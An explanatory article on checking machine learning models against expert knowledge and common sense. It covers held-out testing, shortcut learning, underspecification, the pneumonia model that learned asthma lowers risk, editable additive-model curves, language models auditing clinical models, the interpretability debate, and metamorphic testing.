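# Checking Machine Learning Models Against Common Sense and Expert Knowledge

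## What it means to check a model against existing knowledge

Checking a machine learning model against existing knowledge means comparing its outputs, or what it has learned, with what people already believe to be true about the subject. It is one part of validation, which means gathering evidence that a model is good enough for a stated use. The knowledge may be domain knowledge, which is what specialists in a field consider established, such as laws, mechanisms, typical values and rules of good practice. For example, it takes a cardiologist to recognize that a heart model has a drug's effect backwards. The knowledge may also be common sense, which is what any competent adult can judge without specialist training, such as that a house-price model is wrong to value a flat more highly after its only bathroom is removed.

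The check is appealing partly because it does not need ground truth, the correct answer used to score an output. Often nobody has that answer yet, but an expert can still judge that an output cannot be right, although the expert may be mistaken too.

### The held-out test and what it leaves out

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, sometimes billions of them. Usually, developers collect examples with known answers, such as chest X-rays and the diagnoses doctors eventually reached. A training procedure repeatedly compares the model's output with the known answer and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. A model with enough adjustable numbers could memorise the examples, so developers keep some of them out of training and measure the finished model on those, which is called a held-out test. The resulting score, such as the share of X-rays classified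 correctly, is usually the main figure reported for a model's quality.

The data held back for testing come from the same source as the training data, such as the same hospitals, scanners and years. A good score on them is evidence only about further cases from that source, and even there it depends on the mix of cases. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, give the example of a system that predicts which firms will go bankrupt. Roughly 95 to 98% of US firms survive any given year, so a system could classify 95% of firms correctly without identifying a single one that failed.

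A model can also get the right answers by using a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. Suppose that doctors draw on the skin beside a suspicious mole before photographing it. A skin-cancer model can then score well by detecting ink, even on held-out photographs, because they come from the same clinics and have ink in the same places. The failure appears only when someone tests the model on an unmarked mole.

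A related problem is confounding, in which a third factor produces a misleading association between two things. In records of professional work, that factor is very often the professionals' own actions. O'Keefe and O'Leary describe a bank whose expert predicts that a company will be in poor shape in a year and withdraws support. A year later the company is in poor shape, partly because the bank withdrew. Anyone who uses that case to test a system will count the expert's forecast as correct. In a well-known medical example, a pneumonia model learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. Collecting more data from the same source does not help, because the association really is in the records and more records only strengthen the evidence for it.

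### Equal scores, different models

A model with a good score can be unsound, and if a developer trains several, the held-out test may not help in choosing the best. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) showed why in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a pipeline (the full procedure for training and validating a model) underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. Which one a developer gets may depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the model's starting values and the order in which it receives the examples.

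In the study, first posted as a preprint in 2020, the researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The classifiers had nearly identical accuracy on the normal test, at 75.9% plus or minus 0.11. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use data chosen or altered to probe one requirement. The classifiers' accuracy varied far more on corrupted images. Models that read photographs of the retina diverged similarly when the pictures came from an unfamiliar type of camera, and a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records gave further evidence of the problem.

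D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, where the training setting and the setting of use are mismatched from the start. If ink really does predict cancer in every photograph the developers hold, relying on it improves a model's score on those photographs, and changing the seed will not fix the problem. Under underspecification, a sound model and an unsound one can get the same score, and the seed determines which one training produces. Extra requirements can then pick out the sound model without lowering test performance. The researchers wanted to get those requirements from stress tests informed by domain knowledge, which would check the model against that knowledge.

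Later work has narrowed this 2020 claim. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a standard image classifier 60,000 times. The luckiest and unluckiest runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set, but nearly all of that difference was noise from a finite test set. When he split the test images in half, the top quarter of runs on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02%. However, Jordan found that seeds do produce real differences when the test data differ in kind from the training data, which is the situation D'Amour and colleagues had studied.

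Those differences vary greatly in size. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports minimal variation between seeds across five models and three spreadsheet-style datasets, even on shifted data. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports larger differences among pretrained image models trained to judge whether two shapes match, although the seed changed only the order of the training examples. For the two best configurations, most of the five seeds did well on all three unfamiliar test sets, but one or two did substantially worse on all three.

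In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted one speech recognition model six times on 460 hours of recordings, changing only the random seed. Word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out speech from the same source, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection of recordings, where the seed with the best held-out score did worst. A developer who looked only at the held-out scores would have missed this variation. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the effect but did not remove it. The study covers only six runs of one family of models, and the researchers treat their estimates of spread as rough. In medical imaging, simulations in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) indicate that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that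 one model outperforms another.

So not all models are underspecified, but some newer ones still are. Underspecification matters mainly when a model is used in conditions that differ from those it was trained in, as often happens in practice.

### Outputs, relationships and reasons

A person checking a model has to choose what to compare with existing knowledge. The simplest choice is a single output, such as a diagnosis, a price or a recommended move. This works on any system, including one whose inner workings are secret, but the checker learns only about the cases they examine, which may not include the dangerous one.

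A learned relationship describes how the output changes as an input changes, for example how predicted risk rises or falls with age from 20 to 90. It covers more cases than a single prediction, so a doctor who sees the whole curve can spot a dip at 70 without waiting for a prediction about a 70-year-old patient. This check is possible only if someone can extract the relationship from the model in readable form.

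A checker can also compare the reasons behind a model's output with existing knowledge. O'Keefe and O'Leary distinguish testing a system as a black box from opening it up to see whether it makes "the right decisions for the right reasons". This matters because a diagnosis can be correct even when it is based on something irrelevant, such as ink marks in an image. The expert systems of their day (programs that applied rules and other knowledge gathered from specialists) could often display the chain of rules behind an answer. A modern neural network doesn't provide such a chain, so the checker has to rely on an explanation method, which may itself be inaccurate.

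The knowledge a model is checked against also varies in strength, so some objections to its output carry more weight than others. Rules and laws hold without exception within their scope. For example, the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes sum to one, and a closed system does not create energy. An output that breaks such a rule is wrong however capable the model is, and a computer can often detect the error without an expert. Established facts are weaker grounds for an objection. The finding that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer is among the firmest in medicine, but it describes populations, and a model may be right to give a particular heavy smoker a low risk. Researchers also sometimes revise established facts.

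A radiologist uses skilled judgement when a shadow looks wrong to her before she can say why. Such judgement can be very accurate, but it is hard to write down and differs between experts. It also comes from the cases people have met so far, so a system that goes beyond those cases can make good choices that look bad. The standard example is move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, a Go program, played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which professional commentators took for a mistake.

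### Four causes of a disagreement

From here on, an objection means an expert's judgement that an output or a learned relationship is wrong. An objection shows that the model and the expert disagree, which has at least four possible causes. The examples are invented.

- The model is wrong: a driving model trained on daytime pictures labels a dark lorry at night as open road.
- The data are misleading: a school model concludes that tutoring lowers marks, because the schools gave tutoring only to pupils who were already failing.
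- The received knowledge is wrong: a crop model recommends sowing two weeks earlier than the farming manual, whose dates come from a colder century.
- The model and the expert are answering different questions: an estate agent calls a valuation far too low, but she has the asking price in mind and the model predicts the sale price.

All four can look the same to the expert, and finding out which one applies usually takes information that the objection does not contain. For the lorry, someone has to test the model on more night pictures. For the tutoring, someone has to know how the schools chose the pupils, which further testing on the same records would not reveal. Settling the disagreement between the manual's defenders and the crop model takes a field trial. The estate agent only needs to read the definition of what the model predicts, which is worth trying early because it takes almost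 no effort.

The causes can also occur together. The school model accurately summarizes the school's records but is a very poor guide to whether tutoring works, so whether to blame the model or the data depends on whether the school wanted a summary of its records or a measure of tutoring's effect.

### Face validity and the older expert systems

Builders of computer simulations met these problems well before machine learning became common. Naylor and Finger (1967), in *Verification of Computer Simulation Models*, addressed how to validate models of industrial systems, a question the management literature had largely neglected. Sargent and Balci (2017), in *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, summarise their answer as a procedure with three required stages, each drawn from a school of thought about science. Rationalism requires a model to follow logically from clearly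 stated assumptions, empiricism requires data to support every assumption and outcome, and positive economics requires only that the outcomes be correct.

Later accounts of the procedure begin with a check of face validity, in which people who know the real system judge whether the model and its behaviour seem reasonable. In these accounts, expert approval cannot replace the comparisons with data that follow.

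Sargent, whose tutorials shaped the field's vocabulary, adds two limits. A model is valid only for a given purpose, so approval for one use does not carry over to another. Validity also differs from credibility, the confidence that makes people willing to use a model. An expert's approval gives a model credibility, but how far it is also evidence of accuracy depends on how well the expert knows the system's behaviour under the conditions in question. Face validation is still used for simulations too large and uncertain to test piece by piece, such as war games, though a Turkish review of the practice, *Büyük Ölçekli Benzetim Projelerinde Görünüş Geçerleme*, concludes that nobody can propose a standard method for it.

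Sargent and Balci recount that in work from 1981 they called the chance of rejecting a valid model the builder's risk and the chance of accepting an invalid one the user's risk. They also describe a case from the early 1970s in which the fault was outside the model. Harold Anderson, a doctoral student of Sargent's, compared his simulation of an experimental IBM computer with data from the machine, and the comparison revealed a programming error in the machine's operating system.

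This difficulty was greater for expert systems, because their builders took the knowledge from experts in the first place. O'Keefe and O'Leary consider it "very debatable" whether a sign-off from the expert who supplied the knowledge validates anything, though it is convenient for legal liability. Checking the rules one at a time was not enough either, because faults were more likely to come from missing rules or unforeseen interactions between rules.

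The most common method was to run the system on test cases and count how often it agreed with an expert. O'Keefe and O'Leary object that this treats the expert as always correct. One of them had helped build a personnel selection system, and in some of its test cases the earlier human decision turned out to be wrong.

Their preferred remedy for many systems was a blind comparison in which nobody's answers counted as correct in advance. The evaluation of MYCIN, a medical system developed at Stanford, worked this way. Ten "experts", one of them the program, each analysed ten cases. Eight evaluators then rated each of the hundred results as equivalent to what they would have done themselves, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Blinding mattered because judges who knew an answer came from a computer might expect too little of it or, more often, too much.

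Even in this design, the evaluators' judgement is the final standard. O'Keefe and O'Leary accepted that some systems would have to outperform an expert, but the advantages they had in mind were consistency, speed, freedom from fatigue and the ability to handle more data.

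## Reading the relationships a model has learned: the pneumonia case

The pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk came from an American research project in the mid-1990s that aimed to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Admission costs money and exposes frail patients to other infections, so the researchers wanted a model that estimated each patient's probability of dying. Doctors could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Two decades later, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) described this work and reanalysed one of the project's datasets with an accurate model whose learned relationships people can plot and read.

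### The asthma rule

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they clearly beat logistic regression, an older statistical method that gives each input one fixed weight. The researchers also tried a program that learned if-then rules, which was less accurate, but doctors could read its rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general.

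Doctors consider asthmatic patients with pneumonia to be at high risk, so the rule looked absurd. But Caruana and colleagues report that it matched the records. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. Lecture slides by Caruana (2017) add that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The rule alone cannot show how much each explanation contributed. Either way, the low death rate came from care that asthmatic patients would have lost if a hospital had trusted the rule and sent them home.

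Nobody could read the neural networks in this way. The researchers inferred that the networks had learned the same pattern, since it was in the data. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, such as leaving asthmatic patients out of the training data, but they worried about patterns that nobody had found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers therefore decided not to use the networks on patients and chose logistic regression, although it was less accurate. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct that by changing a single weight.

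### A prediction made of separate curves

The dataset in the 2015 analysis covers 14,199 patients, each described by 46 inputs such as age, temperature, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. Of these patients, 1,542 (10.86%) died. *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, 2023) traces the records to inpatients at 78 hospitals in 23 US states between July 1987 and December 1988. The data therefore include nobody whom a doctor sent home, although an admission decision depends on the risk of sending the patient home.

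Caruana and colleagues used a generalized additive model, in which the prediction is a sum of separate curves, one for each input. They added a few terms for pairs of inputs:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, 1 for a patient who died and 0 for one who survived, so its expected value $E[y]$ is the probability of death, $p$. The link function $g$ converts that probability to another scale, here the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The constant $\beta_0$ is the baseline score shared by all patients, and $x_j$ is the patient's value for input number $j$, such as an age of 82. The function $f_j$ is the curve the model has learned for that input, and $f_j(x_j)$ is its height at the patient's value. The function $f_{ij}$ does the same for two inputs together, and researchers plot it as a coloured map. The model used 46 single inputs and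 10 of their 1,035 possible pairs, so it had 56 terms.

A doctor could get a prediction by looking up one number on each curve and map, adding these numbers to the baseline, and converting the total to a probability. A score of zero leaves the odds of dying unchanged. A score of +1 multiplies them by $e$, about 2.7, and a score of −1 divides them by the same amount.

A training procedure called boosting builds the curves. Each curve starts flat, and boosting adds thousands of small steps that each reduce the remaining error a little. The researchers repeated this on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results. The plot has wide error bars where the 100 versions of a curve differ. Later papers call this kind of model an explainable boosting machine.

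Raising one of the model's curves by 0.1 and lowering another by 0.1 changes no prediction, so the same model could have many different sets of plots. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), which applies the method to lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground in earthquakes, removes this ambiguity by centring each curve so that its average is zero. An input's effect could similarly move freely between its own curve and its pair terms, as *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) points out. The paper describes a "purification" step that prevents this. Without that step, a doctor could approve a harmless-looking asthma curve while the asthma effect was in a map of asthma and age.

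### What readability cost in accuracy

Caruana and colleagues compared the models by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The second column below comes from a larger dataset, where the task was to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days.

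| Model | AUC, pneumonia death | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Random forests and LogitBoost combine too many decision trees for a person to read. The readable additive model matched or beat them on both tasks. The table omits the 1990s neural networks, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia dataset, so the additive model came close to them too.

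The differences between the pneumonia models are small. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained models on five random splits of the same data and found that the AUC of an explainable boosting machine varied by about 0.006 in either direction. The table is therefore better evidence that using a readable model sacrificed little accuracy here than that the readable model was the most accurate.

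The asthma problem also doesn't show up in the AUC. Asthmatic patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set, so a model that ranks them as low risk gets a higher AUC.

### What the curves revealed

The 2015 model learned the asthma pattern again, but this time it was visible in the plots. The model also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, may get earlier and more aggressive care, but they left the matter for further investigation. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the chest pain pattern went unnoticed in the 1990s because the rule learner produced no rule about it. The abstract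 adds heart disease as another case. The earlier worry about undiscovered patterns was therefore justified, at least for this dataset.

Other odd shapes came from the way hospitals kept records. Most patients had a value of zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, because the database used zero when staff had not done the test or had assumed the result was normal. The model gave these patients a lower risk. That makes sense as a prediction, since doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well, but someone reading the curve literally would conclude that a urea level of zero is healthy.

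The heart rate curve rose for very slow and very fast heart rates but was nearly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The data turned out to contain no recorded rates in that range, where most people's heart rates fall. Staff had apparently coded them all as zero, along with the unmeasured ones, and 91% of patients had a zero. If a hospital connected the model to a monitor that reported a real rate of 75, the score would depend on a part of the curve that wasn't based on any data.

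On the age curve, risk stays flat from 18 to 50, rises slowly to 66 and then more steeply, with small jumps at 67 and 86 and an apparent fall after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and changes of insurance might explain the first jump. The second may be an artefact, or doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. They attribute the fall after 100 mainly to the small number of patients that old. These are reasonable guesses, but the curve cannot show which are right. The researchers warn against reading any of the curves as cause and effect, because adding or removing one input and retraining would change the other curves.

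In terms of the four causes of disagreement, the asthma curve accurately describes misleading data, the heart rate curve reflects missing data, and the fall after 100 is probably an error in the model. By reading the curves, the researchers learned which inputs to investigate and over which range of values.

### Changing a curve by hand

Because the model adds its terms together, a person can change one without changing the others. Caruana and colleagues suggest correcting the asthma term by either setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

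Suppose the model gives asthmatic patients a score of −0.2 and a doctor changes it to +0.3 (both scores are invented). The log-odds rise by 0.5, which multiplies the predicted odds of dying by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. For an asthmatic patient whose predicted risk was the average, 10.86%, the edit raises the log-odds from −2.105 to −1.605, the odds from 0.122 to 0.201, and the risk from 10.86% to about 16.7%. The effect in percentage points depends on the patient's original risk. The same edit raises a 2% risk to about 3.3% and a 50% risk to about 62%.

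The +0.3 has no basis in the records. Estimating the true figure would require data on asthmatic patients who did not get special care, and Caruana and colleagues observe that withholding or randomising care to collect such data is usually unethical. Setting the term to zero avoids inventing a number, but it still understates the danger if asthma raises the risk of untreated pneumonia.

Deleting asthma from the inputs and retraining the model instead can be worse, because correlated inputs such as wheezing could then absorb part of its effect. Chang and colleagues describe the same problem with race. A model may show no effect of race because the effect is spread over correlated inputs such as zip code, where a reviewer is less likely to notice it.

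*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that lets doctors redraw a model's curves themselves. They select part of a curve with the mouse and straighten, flatten or raise it. In one example, doctors replaced an uneven stretch of the pneumonia curve with a gradual rise from age 81 to 87. After every change, the tool recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients and for subgroups such as women, and lists other characteristics of the patients affected. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022), a fuller account, adds that users can undo any edit and record their reasons for it, and must confirm every change before saving.

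The 2022 paper follows a physician editing a model of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, trained on records of 26,564 children. The curve relating temperature to risk had a peak at about 96°F. The physician knew of no reason why a child at 96°F should be in more danger than one at 95°F, and so drew a straight line through the peak. The physician also flattened a dip between 103 and 104°F, which might have appeared because doctors waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. Above 104°F, the physician used a function that makes the risk only rise with temperature. The physician commented, "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer."

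That is a judgement about safety, and the paper gives no evidence that the new curve is closer to the truth. Wang and colleagues describe the curve as the risk of dying from sepsis, but the outcome in the training data was whether a child received treatment for sepsis. A dip may show only that doctors treated fewer of those children, so an editor needs to know what the model predicts before deciding that a curve is wrong. The accuracy display does not settle the question either, because correcting a pattern like the one for asthma could lower the score even when the correction protects patients.

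### Right for an insurer, dangerous for admissions

Whether to make the asthma edit depends on how the model will be used. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) calls the original pneumonia model correct for actuarial use and good for health insurance, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

An insurer wants to predict how many of its customers with pneumonia will die, given the care that hospitals ordinarily provide. Asthmatic patients receive intensive care and die less often, so the forecast should reflect that, and raising their risk scores would make it less accurate. An admissions doctor, however, needs to know what will happen if a patient goes home. The model has no data on that, and if the doctor sent asthmatic patients home because of their low risk scores, they would lose the intensive care that kept their risk low.

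So a doctor is right to object to the asthma curve when the model guides patient care, but wrong when an insurer uses it, even though the curve and the medical facts are the same. This illustrates Sargent's point that a model is valid only for a given purpose. The curve can also go out of date, and would mislead the insurer too if hospitals stopped sending asthmatic patients to intensive care.

### When equally accurate methods draw different curves

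A curve is useful to read only if it reflects the data. Chang and colleagues compared several ways of fitting additive models on ten datasets and found that four of them had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of one another, yet their curves could differ a great deal. On records of defendants in Florida, one model showed a strong effect of race on reoffending risk, while another of similar accuracy showed no racial bias, so a reviewer who saw only the second would have had no reason to object.

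The researchers then built a test in which they knew the true curves. They kept the patients' real inputs but replaced the real outcomes with outcomes generated by an additive model of known shape. They fitted each method to these data and measured how far its curves lay from the true ones. Scores run from 0 for the worst method in the comparison to 100 for the best, and each method's score here is its lowest across five kinds of generating model. On the pneumonia data, splines (smooth curves joined from several pieces) scored 3.6 and the explainable boosting machine scored 40.0. Their AUCs on the real outcomes were nearly equal, at 0.852 and 0.853, so comparing accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

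Methods that fit smooth curves can hide abrupt changes that are really in the data. In an intensive-care dataset, missing values of a blood-oxygen measure had been filled in with the average, 332. Doctors rarely take this measurement in healthier patients, so a group of low-risk people all had the value 332. Boosted trees showed a sharp drop in risk at that value, while splines smoothed it away and distorted the curve on both sides.

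Tree-based methods have the opposite weakness. In the same dataset they showed dips in risk at blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to doctors starting stronger treatment at those thresholds. But when the researchers generated outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based methods still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. The treatment explanation may be right for the real patients, but the fitting method can also create such features, and we can't tell which happened from how persuasive the medical explanation is. A sensible precaution is to fit the model in more than one way and investigate the features that persist, preferably on new data.

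Readers can also misinterpret the curves. Lengerich and colleagues noticed that experts who are new to centred curves focus too much on whether a section lies above or below zero and too little on its shape. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) examines how a curve's appearance, such as how smooth or jagged it is, affects the mental effort of reading it. Neither study measures how often a doctor would catch something like the asthma pattern, which would require an experiment with known faults. In the 2015 paper, the researchers were able to find such patterns, but they had known about the asthma one for twenty years.

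The method is also harder to use on large models. The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues accept that nobody can examine that many carefully. They suggest sorting the terms by importance. This helps with common patterns, but a term that matters only to a small group, such as pregnant patients, could end up far down the list.

### Language models as readers of curves

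A language model can review 4,000 curves without fatigue, and its training text includes a great deal of medicine. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, converted each curve into a list of intervals and heights and gave the lists to OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 read off the correct height in 64 of 75 attempts, recognised 11 of 12 curves that only rise or only fall, and found the largest jump in 27 of 31. GPT-3.5 got 3, 2 and 9 right on the same tasks. GPT-4 also flagged the creatinine curve in the pneumonia model because it showed risk falling at very high levels of this marker of kidney trouble. A clinician rated the comment as accurate and potentially useful.

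Lengerich and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a ranked list of surprises in the whole pneumonia model. It named heart rate, blood pressure, albumin, a type of white blood cell, creatinine and sodium. It left out asthma, the most famous surprise in the dataset. It also listed as a surprise that risk fell as blood pressure rose, which is doubtful because very low pressure is a well-known danger sign in hospital patients. GPT-3.5, given no model, still described five surprising patterns and offered an explanation for each.

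Another example in the same paper shows that experts can miss an error in a fluent answer. When asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, GPT-4 converted the height of the age curve, 0.29, to a probability and answered 57.2%. Lengerich and colleagues call this correct, but the calculation leaves out the baseline. Adding 0.29 to the baseline log-odds of about −2.1 gives a risk of roughly 14%. The 57% figure should also have looked wrong because only about 11% of the patients died.

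Newer systems are far more capable, and Liu and Yang (2026) measured their errors systematically in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made 24 copies, each with one deliberate flaw. In some copies, they reversed the effect of an established risk factor, which resembles the asthma problem. GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, audited each of the 32 models three times. It could not see inside them, so it submitted invented patients and studied the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits.

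It also produced many other complaints. Of the 1,089 that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance, though they had expected at most 10% to fail. Most of the failed complaints described real but small steps in the model's output, and about 15% of all the checkable complaints described something that was not there. The unexpected relationships it reported in the unflawed models did worse. Only 11% of 601 held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs.

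Liu and Yang also wrote a script for this task, and it found all 24 flaws. They knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it and gave it a list of established risk factors, so the comparison favours the script. Still, the result suggests that a simple program may check a model as well as a language model does when people can write down what they expect. The language model is more useful for finding flaws that nobody has listed, but its reports need to be checked against the model being examined, and any supposed medical discovery needs to be checked against data from new patients.

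### Whether a model has to make sense

The pneumonia researchers rejected their most accurate models because they could not inspect them. Two papers from 2019 set out the main positions in the dispute over whether that was the right policy.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that decisions with serious consequences should be made with models people can understand directly. A separate explanation of an opaque model can misdescribe it, and an explanation that was always right would make the opaque model unnecessary. She also disputes that readable models are usually less accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. She thinks developers should have to show that no readable model performs as well before they use an opaque one.

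The philosopher Alex John London replies to this general demand in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without a full explanation. They accept these drugs because studies show that they help, and they have often had to abandon treatments that rested on convincing theories. London would therefore judge a model by its demonstrated accuracy and reliability at a specific task. Sacrificing accuracy to make a model understandable may harm patients.

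Part of this dispute is empirical, and the evidence so far is mixed. In Liu and Yang's stroke data, logistic regression and the explainable boosting machine both scored 0.794 for each of two outcomes, slightly ahead of boosted trees and neural networks, which supports Rudin. But in the intensive-care data used by Chang and colleagues, random forests reached an AUC of 0.860, compared with 0.835 for the best additive model. For images, each input is a single pixel, so a separate curve for each one would be meaningless.

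The harder disagreement is about when evidence of a problem becomes available. London's standard would also rule out using the pneumonia model for admissions, since nobody had shown that it was accurate for patients sent home. A prospective trial could provide that evidence, but if it followed the model's advice, it would endanger asthmatic patients before anyone detected the problem. Reading the model's curves can reveal the problem before a trial. The aspirin comparison is weaker here because a drug trial measures what happens when doctors give the drug, whereas the pneumonia records describe patients whose care the model never influenced. London is right that a sensible-looking curve is no substitute for a trial, but the pneumonia case suggests that reading the model should come first when using a readable model sacrifices little accuracy.

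US insurance regulators face this question when they review insurers' pricing methods, which many states require insurers to file. A filing may include inputs with no obvious connection to claims, such as a score based on a customer's credit history. In 2020, a task force of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate, completed a white paper called *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*. It advises reviewers to obtain a rational explanation of why an increase in each input should raise or lower the predicted losses. The explanation should go beyond a correlation but need not prove a cause.

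Actuaries' own rules are less strict. *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12*, as revised in 2005, requires a characteristic used to classify risks to be related to expected outcomes, but does not require the actuary to establish cause and effect. An actuary could therefore comply by showing a reliable statistical relationship and still be unable to answer the regulator's question. The regulator's text does not require proof of cause either, but it does require a plausible explanation for the relationship before an insurer may base prices on it.

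Under the regulator's test, an insurer could truthfully explain the asthma curve by pointing to intensive care. That explanation would justify using the curve in pricing, but it would also show why the curve is unsafe for admissions. The test's weakness is that people can usually think of a reason once they have seen a result, and GPT-3.5 gave one without seeing any result. A stricter reviewer could ask the insurer to state the expected direction of each effect before fitting the model, then have a computer enforce it with a shape constraint, which requires a curve to only rise or only fall.

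## Turning rules and physical laws into automatic tests

If a reviewer can state in advance which way an effect should go, a computer can test the model by changing one input, running the model again and comparing the two outputs. The reviewer does not have to read the model's curves, so the test works even on a model that nobody can interpret. It also needs no ground truth, because the rule is about how the outputs should relate to each other.

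### Metamorphic relations

Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. According to *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024), Tsong Yueh Chen proposed testing with these rules in the late 1990s, for programs whose outputs nobody can check directly. For example, the sine of 1.3 must equal the sine of π − 1.3, so a program that returns clearly different values for the two has a fault, even if the tester knows neither value. Testers can apply the same logic to a chess engine that plays better than any person, because they do not need to know the best move.

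For two inputs, the rule has this form:

$$P(x_1, x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; Q\big(f^*(x_1),\, f^*(x_2)\big)$$

Here $x_1$ is the source input, such as a real loan application, and $x_2$ is the follow-up input, the same application after a change. $P$ is the condition that links the two inputs. The function $f^*$ always gives the correct output, and $Q$ is the condition that the correct outputs must satisfy. The tester doesn't know $f^*$, and runs the actual model, $f$, on both inputs. If $P$ holds but $f(x_1)$ and $f(x_2)$ do not satisfy $Q$, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, though the test does not show which. *GenMorph* (2023) presents a program that searches for such relations automatically and uses this two-input form, but a relation can link any number of inputs.

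In this invented example, a model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. For a woman who earns $40,000 a year, it gives 0.71. The tester raises her income to $50,000, changes nothing else and gets 0.66. These estimates violate the rule that a higher income alone never lowers the probability of repayment. If the rule is correct, either 0.71 is too high or 0.66 is too low, or both.

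Passing the test proves much less, because inaccurate estimates can also satisfy the rule. Estimates of 0.10 and 0.12 pass even if the true probabilities are 0.80 and 0.85, and a model that gives everybody 0.50 always passes.

The proof also depends on the rule being true. If the lender does not verify incomes, a claimed income far above the usual pay for the applicant's job may be a sign of fraud. The lower estimate could then be right, much as the asthma curve was right for an insurer.

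### From an expert's rule to a count of violations

*Exploring a Test Data-Driven Method for Selecting and Constraining Metamorphic Relations* (2023) divides the procedure into five steps: collect some initial inputs, list the rules, change the inputs as each rule requires, run the system on both versions, and compare the outputs. A computer can do the last three steps, and most of the human work comes before and after them.

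The first step is to get the rules from an expert. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) describes this as manual work that requires a deep understanding of both the system and its subject. Asking the expert a narrow question probably helps. For example, a loan officer may struggle to list everything she knows about credit, but she can say which changes to an application could never make it worse.

The tester then has to decide whether the rule is exact. Converting a patient's height from inches to centimetres should never change a diagnosis, but the income rule has exceptions. Duque-Torres and Pfahl (2023), in *Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline*, propose attaching constraints that specify when a rule should hold. The lender could apply the income rule only to applications with verified incomes. That would produce fewer false alarms but leave the other applications unchecked.

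Generating the pairs is hard because inputs depend on one another. An applicant who earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,000 a month towards debts has a debt ratio of 25%. If her income rises to $5,000, the ratio falls to 20%. If a program raises her income but leaves the ratio at 25%, the new example implies debt payments of $1,250, so the rule no longer applies to the pair. Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI*, describe the same problem in explanation methods that query a model with synthetic examples, which often break the constraints of the subject, and they discard any example that violates a hard constraint, such as the order of events in time.

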